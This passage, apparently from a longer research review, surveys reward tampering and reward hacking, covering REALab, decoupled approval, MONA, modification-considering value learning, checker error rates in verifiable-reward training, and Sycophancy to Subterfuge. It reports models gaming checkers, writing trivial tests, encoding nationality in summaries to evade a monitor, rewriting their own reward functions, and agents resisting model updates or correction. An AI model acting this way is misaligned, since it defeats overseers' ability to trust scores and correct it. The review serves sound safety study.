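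This proves that a solution exists but may not help designers find one. To write such a reward function, they must already know what the agent should do at every step, in which case they could program it to do that. A useful reward function would recognise when the task is complete and let the agent find an efficient way to complete it, but recognising completion is difficult if the agent can distort the evidence. A history-based reward also can't prevent reward-function tampering by itself, because the original function can't penalise the agent once it has been replaced, so it has to be combined with one of the designs that protect the reward function.

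### Rewarding what the agent believes

Bill Hibbard proposed a different remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. To plan well, an agent needs a predictive model and a belief state $B_t$ that summarises what it has learned so far. The reward becomes $R(B_t;\Theta)$, so observations affect it only by informing the agent's beliefs. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera, the camera shows a diamond, but the agent doesn't believe it has gained one if it knows it put the picture there.

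The agent might instead tamper with its beliefs. For example, a model might represent 90 percent confidence in one state and 10 percent in another as $(0.9, 0.1)$. A replacement model might list the two states in the opposite order, so the same belief becomes $(0.1, 0.9)$. An unchanged reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. Further training could have the same effect as deliberate tampering.

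The two versions of planning differ here too. An agent that foresees the effect of a new model has a reason to preserve its old one, so it may resist training that would make its predictions more accurate. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores this effect has no reason to influence its model if the model is private and the reward function stays fixed.

This prevents input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can look for a belief state that the function wrongly scores as success, which is a form of reward gaming. As critics of built-in reward functions argue, it is hard to write a function that reads the internal representations of a future system. A stable model at least makes this possible in principle, because the same beliefs keep the same representation.

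The agent must also be able to find out how the task is going. A belief state contains no information that was missing from the history it summarises, and a model trained to predict observations keeps track of diamonds only if they affect what the agent may see later. Rocks and diamonds meets this condition because the agent's first views are accurate and trying to add a fifth fake clears the camera, so tracking the real diamonds improves the model's predictions. If the camera could never be cleared, the model might not learn to track them. The designers can respond by giving reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, which gives the agent a reason to keep its view clear.

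### Users who change

The designs so far assume one fixed intended task. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and let the agent's actions change what the user wants. In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. He would hate this at first, so the first exposure scores $-100$ by his initial judgement. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later exposure scores $+100$ by his new judgement. A system that scores each step by Bob's judgement at the time will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

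Scoring everything by Bob's initial judgement resembles current-RF optimisation with a reward function that nobody updates. It works well if Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, because the system then leaves him alone. But if he already believes them, the system keeps showing them to him, which prevents him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They give a similar example of a therapy chatbot trained on the judgement of a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them.

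Using the initial judgement doesn't remove the incentive to influence people either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. By his initial judgement, the assistant should still push him into it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for dealing with changing preferences. Each one either risks influencing people in undesirable ways or is so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour in many situations. The researchers don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

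### A protected reward can still be wrong

Designers can combine several of these approaches. A TI-ignoring current-RF agent with belief-based rewards has no reason to tamper with its reward function or that function's inputs, as long as the assumptions hold and the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues analyse only what an agent would do if it maximised the stated objective. Since training can produce an agent that pursues a different goal, choosing the right objective doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will behave this way.

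Everitt and colleagues also say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. If the CoinRunners boat had been a current-RF agent, it would still have circled the lagoon, because circling scored highest under its original reward function. In rocks and diamonds, the TI-ignoring agent gathers diamonds only because a user who knows the right settings stands in its path. Without the user, it would gather rocks and never touch a setting tile.

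## Do the designs against tampering work in experiments?

Several designs have worked in small simulated environments, where agents mostly did the intended task even though tampering would have earned them more reward. But each time, the researchers supplied something a real project might lack, such as a supervisor who already knew the solution or a set of experiences free of tampering. Only one of the designs below was tried on a language model, using tasks with two steps each.

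### Putting the reward inside the world

Ordinary simulators can't test these designs because they give the agent no opportunity to tamper. The simulator computes the reward in its own code and passes it straight to the learning algorithm, so nothing the agent does inside the simulated world can change the number after it is computed.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform built at DeepMind without this secure channel. In its simulated 3D world, the agent learns its reward only from the positions of physical objects. In the main version, the reward is the distance between two blocks along one axis. At every step the simulator sets the reward by moving one of them, the offset block, and the agent reads the distance. The agent can also push, carry or throw either block. If it moves the offset block, the next reading is false, but the simulator then puts the block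 back. If it moves the other one, the base block, every later reading is false, because the simulator still places the offset block relative to where the base block started. For example, an agent that carries the base block 20 units in the right direction will read a reward of 1 as 21 for the rest of the episode.

The simulator also keeps the true score, which the agent never sees, and records any difference between the reward it set and the reward the agent read. The second measure is useful because clumsiness alone can give an agent a low true score. Neither measure shows whether an agent knocked a block over on purpose, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each design with a baseline agent.

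### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used the platform to test a new form of decoupled feedback. In the earlier theory, an agent receives reports about states other than the one it is in. In the new form, the agent asks for feedback on an action in its current state, which may not be the action it takes.

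The feedback is approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its later consequences. The agent therefore only has to pick the action with the highest approval at each step. This alone doesn't prevent tampering, because an agent that moves a block and then reads a high score for doing so learns to move blocks.

Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor to score the other, $k$. It then uses the score it reads to make $k$ more or less likely, and learns nothing directly about $a$.

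In a small example from the paper, the supervisor gives a score of 1 for the intended action and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent reads. Suppose the agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action | True approval | Average score when the agent asks about the action it takes | Average score with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
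| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With decoupling, the false 10 arrives in half of all steps, whichever action the agent asked about. It raises both averages by 5, so the intended action stays ahead by 1. If the agent tampered 90 percent of the time, both averages would rise by 9 and the difference would still be 1.

The proof for policy-gradient methods generalises this. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval and $c_{s'}$ the amount that the next state $s'$ adds to the reading. The average update is

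$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so an equal bonus for every action cancels out. On average, the agent therefore learns as it would from uncorrupted approval, although the false scores still add noise.

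This requires the corruption to be a fixed amount that depends on the state and not on the question. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for questions about those same actions. An example would be a personal assistant persuading its user that persuasion is helpful.

The Q-learning version needs a further correction. The policy changes during training, so when the agent tampers often, it also asks about tampering often, and high false scores coincide with those questions. To cancel this effect, the algorithm makes smaller updates for actions it asks about frequently. In the two-action example, the algorithm preferred the intended action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction and in 15 without it.

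### Results with apples and blocks

The main test was a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room, and standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. An episode counted as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
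|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL, penalised by a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agents with ordinary approval collected apples until their route passed a block, which they then picked up. With decoupled approval and policy gradients, tampering fell to 6 percent. The rate was the same for the agent with a secure channel, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably bumped into them by accident.

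The detector did worst, although it had caught every episode in which an earlier agent tampered. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

The largest improvement came from replacing rewards with approval, before any decoupling, and approval carried far more information than rewards. The simulated supervisor was a neural network from an agent that had already learned the task through a secure channel, so the approval agents were learning from something close to a complete solution. Decoupling accounts for the smaller drop in tampering, from 18 to 6 percent with policy gradients. Each figure averages only two training runs, but tampering rates for these agents varied by less than three percentage points between runs, so the drop is probably real. The difference in true score, 13.4 against 13.7, is too small to mean much.

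A second 3D task gives no evidence for decoupling, because its simulated supervisor penalised tampering and even the ordinary approval agents tampered in only 1 percent of episodes. However, in 1,000 randomly generated ten-state environments, decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80 percent of the supervisor's score every time, while ordinary approval did so 35 percent of the time.

These neural-network agents learned from camera views over about 100 million steps, a richer test than the usual gridworld. No person could score that many actions. Decoupling also makes a human supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to imagine what would have followed from actions the agent never took.

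### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Later work from Google DeepMind keeps the approval and drops the decoupling. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address hacks that take several steps, where an early action earns nothing itself but sets up a false reward later. An ordinary agent learns such plans because training credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) cuts that link. At step $i$, the two kinds of training maximise

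$$\underbrace{r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots}_{\text{ordinary RL}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{r^I_i + r^A_i}_{\text{MONA}},$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's judgement of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing how things turn out. Preparing a later hack then earns the agent nothing, unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer. In terms of causal influence diagrams, no path leads from an action to a reward the agent maximises through any later state. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

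The clearest test of tampering was a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. It is meant to push in one box, which the camera detects, ending the episode. The agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box, and this raises its total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, and the one-step MONA agent did not. But the approval in the main version came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended, so this agent's training signal, too, already contained the solution. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizon still gave good performance without tampering.

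The other two experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, on two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and was then rewarded for writing code that passed them, so it wrote part of its own reward function. A second model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high observed reward but did poorly on separate, thorough tests. Across ten training runs per method, MONA led to lower observed reward but better code. Both methods gave the same rewards at each step and differed only in the credit for later steps. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training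 to improve it.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's finances only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned a hidden code for nationality. Its summary was mildly favourable for a Welsh applicant with $355 a year left after expenses, but for an otherwise identical English applicant it emphasised how little money was left. Swapping the nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's unchanged. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

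A monitoring model penalised mentions of nationality, but the penalty may not be why the agent hid this information. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that it rewarded mentions, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the agent's model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

### What MONA gives up

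An overseer who can't see the point of a good plan won't approve its first step. Farquhar and colleagues think that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because its value surprised even the best human players. A competent overseer limits the loss. They prove that the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the reward that expert could expect to collect from the next state onwards.

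Checking what actually happens in order to improve the approval brings the hacking back. In the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the decision-making model finish each episode and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through its tone again, because the frozen model responded to it.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. On the second turn of the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge, which may be hard when a single step is a long piece of work.

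A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced the stable collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent. The language-model results are evidence that the method can work beyond gridworlds, but those tasks had only two steps, the minimum for a multi-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They recommended better monitoring for the time being because they thought developers could still notice and correct most hacks.

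### Checking an experience before learning from it

In current-RF optimisation, an agent judges a possible change by its current reward function. This idea remained mostly theoretical until recently. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses it to filter what an agent learns from. The agent learns a reward model $R_\psi$ and a value function $Q_\theta$.

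Their version of rocks and diamonds illustrates the procedure. A switch changes the observed reward for a rock in the goal area from $-1$ to $+10$. The agent first trains in a copy of the world without the switch. Later, in the full world, it flips the switch, delivers a rock and observes a reward far above what its reward model predicted. The mismatch triggers a check:

1. The agent makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
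2. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores the results with its present reward model and value function.
3. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience and the episode restarts. Otherwise it keeps the experience and learns from it as usual.

Each simulated run of $n$ steps gets the score

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\,Q_\theta(s_n,a_n),$$

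where $\hat r_t$ is the reward that $R_\psi$ predicts for step $t$ and the last term estimates everything that comes later.

The copy that learned about the $+10$ goes after rocks, which the current reward model still scores as bad, so the agent rejects the experience. Comparing the policy before and after a single update doesn't work, because one update hardly changes behavior, and by the time behavior does change, the value function already favors the hack.

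If these scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the agent never accepts an experience that would make the trained copy worse by more than $2\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers one check at a time, and nothing ensures that $\varepsilon$ is small.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. One robot, a jointed arm, could earn a false bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a certain spot for 15 frames, as if pressing a hidden button. The other two could earn false bonuses by moving in ways that triggered sensor faults. Ordinary learners pursued the false rewards. The filtered agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven environments, and in the robot tasks they did much better than agents that stopped learning after the initial training.

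A simpler baseline weakens the case for the filter. The researchers froze the reward model after the initial training and let an agent learn from its predictions with no checks. This agent did as well as agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. The filter clearly helped in one, where an agent can take a forbidden shortcut that is penalized only when a supervisor is present. In the remaining environment, the clearest case of reward-input tampering in the set, an agent that waters tomatoes can step onto a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The filter worked there only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that the illusion didn't affect. That comparison isn't fair, because the filter started with the information that this kind of tampering hides.

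The method depends heavily on its early training. In one gridworld, 300 steps of tampering-free experience were enough for every run to avoid the hack, but without any the agent hacked like an ordinary learner. The filter also shares two drawbacks of current-RF optimisation. It would have let the racing boat keep circling, and it could reject a user's correction, much as a current-RF agent that foresees a change to its goal tries to avoid it.

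All these agents were small, and in the gridworlds their networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. In every environment except one gridworld, they also relied on the researchers' own simulation of the environment to compare the two copies. With the default gridworld settings, a single check takes 10,000 updates, which matches the number of steps in the agent's entire training in the full world. Because most experiences don't trigger a check, training the robots took only 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. For a large language model, the same procedure would require training two copies of the model for every suspicious experience.

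## How accurate are the automatic checkers that stand in for an oracle?

Automatic checkers can be almost perfectly accurate on the narrow question they test, but their measured error rates range from near zero to more than 50%. The error rate alone doesn't predict how much harm the errors will do in training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train language models on maths and code. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The program may compare the answer with a known one, run code against tests or verify a formal proof. A widely used learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards for the group more likely.

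An automatic checker can give false rewards without anyone tampering with it, and a model that learns to collect them is gaming the reward. Such a checker still looks much like an unhackable oracle. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, note that the developers of one training method described exact answer matching as unhackable.

### What each kind of checker settles

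An answer checker tests whether the final answer matches a reference under its own matching rules. It ignores the reasoning, so two mistakes that cancel out earn full reward, and it can't detect a wrong reference. Matching can also fail over trivial differences. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four checkers, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent. With one library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures, so a correct expression could fail because a full stop followed it. Another checker allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every off-by-one answer it was tested on, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

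Models don't produce these rewrites at equal rates, so Xin's figures are not error rates for training. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for checkers on model answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

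Some published error rates are easy to misread. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar figure as a false-negative rate, but a false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, which may be much lower. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the checker rejects all the wrong ones and 63 of the correct ones. About 39 percent of its rejections are mistakes, but its false-negative rate is 7 percent.

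Tests check a program only on the inputs they try, so a sorting program may pass them all and still crash on an empty list. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software bugs that counts a model's fix as correct if it passes the tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 2026 audit repeatedly tried to find wrong fixes that would pass, and found one for 28.5 percent of the tasks it sampled. Developers use this benchmark to compare models, so the result shows that wrong fixes can pass the tests but not what a model would learn if the tests were its reward. Adding tests can also cause correct fixes to be rejected. When a language model wrote replacement tests in the same audit, 61.9 percent were defective and rejected the reference fix.

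A proof checker determines whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must first translate the original problem into that statement. If the translator mistakenly assumes that a number is both above 3 and below 2, any conclusion follows, and a model can earn the reward without solving the problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five benchmarks written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Their automated checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and mechanically confirmed 398 faults, including vacuous theorems of this kind and statements with counterexamples. If the formal statement is false, even a model that solves the intended problem is wrongly rejected, because it can't prove the statement.

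A checker may also test accurately for something that accompanies success but is not success itself. In one logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe, models had to infer a rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels. Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on 74 percent of hard tasks.

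### Correcting for random errors

If a checker's errors are random and their rates are known, a simple formula makes its scores right on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted it from work on mislabelled data. Let $p$ be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and $f$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If the true score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the observed score averages

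$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed}\mid\text{true}] = p + (1-p-f)\times\text{true}.$$

Solving for the true score gives the correction:

$$\text{corrected} = \frac{\text{observed} - p}{1-p-f}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $f = 0.2$, a pass counts as $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.29$ and a fail as $-0.1/0.7 \approx -0.14$. A correct answer passes 80 percent of the time, so it averages $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 \approx 1$. A wrong answer passes 10 percent of the time and averages $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 \approx 0$.

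The corrected scores vary more than the true ones, so the agent needs more data. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows with $1/(1-p-f)^2$. The bound roughly doubles in this example and is 100 times larger when the two error rates add up to 0.9.

GRPO can cancel the correction completely, because it subtracts the group's average score and divides by the spread, which removes any fixed shift or rescaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction after this step. They also propose a version that needs only $f$, in which a pass has weight $f$ and a fail has weight $f-1$. With the same error rates, the weights are 0.2 and $-0.8$. Correct answers then average 0 and wrong ones $-0.7$, so the model learns by moving away from wrong answers.

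To estimate $f$ during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. A 7-billion-parameter maths model trained this way averaged 43.1 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 41.1 percent for the same model trained on uncorrected rule-based rewards. When a language model judged every answer instead, the average was only 29.6 percent, not much above the 25.2 percent from before training.

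The sign of the denominator $1-p-f$ also determines whether training works. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under random errors, the model improves if it is positive, learns nothing if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Experiments mostly match this, but some models tolerate fewer errors than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, one Qwen model still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they flipped 30 percent.

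### When the model can find the errors

The correction assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose the checker accepts anything containing a certain phrase. At first, 10 percent of the model's wrong answers contain the phrase and none of its correct ones do. The checker rejects all other wrong answers and 20 percent of correct ones, so $p = 0.1$ and $f = 0.2$, as before. But a wrong answer with the phrase gets a corrected reward of 1.29 every time, while a correct answer without it averages 1. Adding the phrase raises the model's reward whether or not the answer is right.

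Once every answer contains the phrase, the checker accepts everything, much like a shower that always shows the maximum reward. Then $p = 1$, $f = 0$ and the formula's denominator is zero. Re-estimating the error rates can't repair the formula, because a pass no longer indicates whether an answer is correct.

Cai and colleagues tested their corrections on errors that depended on the format of the answer, and both still helped. However, only the rate of wrong rejections varied with format. The rate of wrong acceptances was always 20 percent, so the model could not get more wrong answers accepted by using a particular phrase or format.

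In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested exploitable errors by deliberately putting them into the checker used to train small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program can compute the true answers for this task.

| Error added to the checker | What the models learned | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | No special behavior | Slower learning, usually to a similar level |
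| Rejects correct answers in a common format | To avoid the format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in English | To answer in Chinese, or to confuse the language detector with repeated words | Much slower learning |
| Accepts near misses | To get close enough | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | To open with the word and then mostly reason correctly | Stops improving early |
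| Accepts anything containing "python" | To write Python-like code and make up its output | Collapses |

With the "python" error, the model ended with 0.6 percent of its answers correct, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean checker. The "Certainly" error had a very different effect because answers beginning with that word usually contained sound arithmetic, whereas answers with Python code did not, since the model couldn't run the code. The effect also depended on how often the model used the phrase before training. A phrase that was rare and came with bad answers tended to disappear before the model could learn to exploit it.

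When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the true answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because training pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. Using the true checker on every tenth step prevented the early stops. Preventing the "python" collapse required the true checker on every second step, and even then the models kept using the trigger in most cases.

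Models also find checker errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve answers starting with phrases typical of careful reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94 percent of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

Weak tests don't always teach a model to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same small coding model on 250 short Python tasks with either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about a hundred per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart. Wrong programs passed about as often at the end of training as at the start, and the untrained model already wrote similar ones, so training apparently didn't teach the model to look for gaps in the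 tests. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a more capable model trained for longer might behave differently.

Errors in the reference answers are harder to classify, because a wrong reference rewards one particular wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce that answer only if the model sometimes gives it. Researchers disagree about how much damage such errors do. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct references with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen tolerated this for up to 70 percent of maths and science questions, but its performance on graph problems fell at 50 percent. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) did not find this tolerance after checking that its wrong references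 were wrong. It also found that five improved algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' second correction, did no better than plain GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4 percent of the references that this study first took to be wrong were correct, so studies that skip the check may underestimate the damage.

### Gold reward models

Researchers can compare a checker with the truth in arithmetic, but for tasks such as writing a good summary they often use a "gold" reward model as a stand-in oracle. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller "proxy" models on its judgements and optimised a language model against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

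The gold model can score any number of outputs, so researchers can see when optimisation stops helping and how this depends on the size of the proxy or the amount of data. But the experiment measures disagreement between two models, so it can't show whether people would agree with the gold model. If both models have the same weakness, exploiting it looks like progress.

In a 2026 study described by Gupta and Joshi, models trained against simple judges learned to fool them, and the gold judge exposed the failure. When the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the model learned to produce outputs that fooled the gold judge as well. These outputs also won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a public creative-writing benchmark. Adding more judges may not help much, since another study found that the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that their votes were worth about two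 independent ones.

A gold judge's scores also reflect any mistakes in its instructions. In one experiment on medical answers, a strong judge did not make more errors in applying its scoring criteria as training went on. But judges not shown the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts, which suggests that the criteria themselves were flawed.

Tests used as a gold standard need checking too. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and could verify that only about half were wrong. Treating the larger set as the truth would roughly double the number of wrong programs that the original tests appear to accept.

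### Can any program be a perfect checker?

For some tasks, no program can be a perfect checker. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a checker that decides whether to replace a program with a proposed new version. The checker is sound if it never accepts a version that isn't better, and complete if it never rejects one that is. The paper proves that no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete for every possible program.

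Suppose success means printing 1, and the current program prints 0. A new version contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the new version's own code. It prints 0 if the checker would accept it and 1 if the checker would reject it. Accepting the new version therefore lets through a program that is no better, while rejecting it discards a real improvement. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

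Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, an older result that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the checker, and they extend the proof to a procedure that only has to find one improvement among the proposals. Letting the checker make random choices doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every input. Keeping the checker's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a checker that consults a person.

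The result has limited bearing on current training because it concerns the worst possible program and rules out only having both guarantees at once. For example, a checker that accepts only versions with a valid proof of improvement is sound and sometimes useful, though it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem also doesn't prevent a checker from recognising that 0.5 equals ½. The errors measured in the studies above had causes such as a stray full stop or a missing test, and none required a self-referring program.

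The argument also fails under a time limit, which practical checkers already use. If success means printing 1 within a million steps, a checker can run each candidate for a million steps and see whether it prints 1. The self-referring candidate fails this test because it would have to run the whole checker, which takes longer than the limit.

But the checker is then perfect only for the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues give an example with ten tasks. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly to meet the limit, so it scores 0. Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. After five updates the program scores 5, but it can now solve only five of the tasks, even with more time. Judged by the time-limited score, the checker was right to accept every update. This failure involves no self-reference, and the checker could catch it by occasionally running the tasks with a longer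 limit.

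## Do today's language models tamper with what scores them?

Language models have tampered with what scores them in several experiments, and AI agents have tried to do so in at least one evaluation that wasn't designed to make them try. It is less clear why. The model may be pursuing reward, it may have learned in training to get tests to pass by any means, or it may have been given a task it can't complete honestly.

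Interfering with a scorer is reward tampering in the strict sense only when the score is used as a reward to train the model. An evaluation score normally only measures the model, so interfering with the scorer there doesn't count, even if the behavior looks the same.

### When the score trains the model

In the best-known early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments that gave them increasing scope to game the reward. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the models then sometimes rewrote their own reward functions in environments they hadn't trained in. This was reward-function tampering, although their training had taught them only to game the reward.

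The models tampered less than 1 percent of the time. Denison and colleagues then retrained them not to game their tasks, and also trained them to be harmless, but neither eliminated the tampering.

The low rate is only partly reassuring. The models had never been rewarded for tampering, so the rate shows how often they tamper before training could reinforce it. If a model found a successful hack once in several hundred attempts, training could make the hack more common. The model might also stop producing the hack before learning to exploit it, as happened with some of the rare trigger phrases that Egashira and colleagues planted in their arithmetic checker.

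Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of behavior that could lead to a loss of control over AI. Three members of the team separately judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole behavior and would hold outside the experiment. They rated the tampering experiment "proceed with caution" on all three counts. Their main reservation is that ordinary training may contain nothing like the experiment's artificial series of environments. They accept that models can tamper but are uncertain whether they would do so under natural conditions.

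*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests a much simpler arrangement, in which a model grades its own work and the grade is its reward. The paper first proves that tampering is the best policy under certain conditions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step on average, which is less than 1. Suppose also that one action, available in every state, always makes the observed reward 1. An agent that takes this action at every step collects $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any policy can collect. An agent that does one step of honest work and then tampers forever collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The honest step therefore loses at least

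$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}}.$$

If the reward for honest work is at most 0.8, for example, each honest step loses at least 0.2. The discount factor $\gamma$ cancels, so the loss is just as large for an agent that maximizes only its next reward, such as one trained with MONA. Unlike in Nayebi's similar proof, the tampering needn't be permanent or yield more reward than perfect work, but the agent must be able to repeat it at any time.

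The experiment used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and had one of three arrangements:

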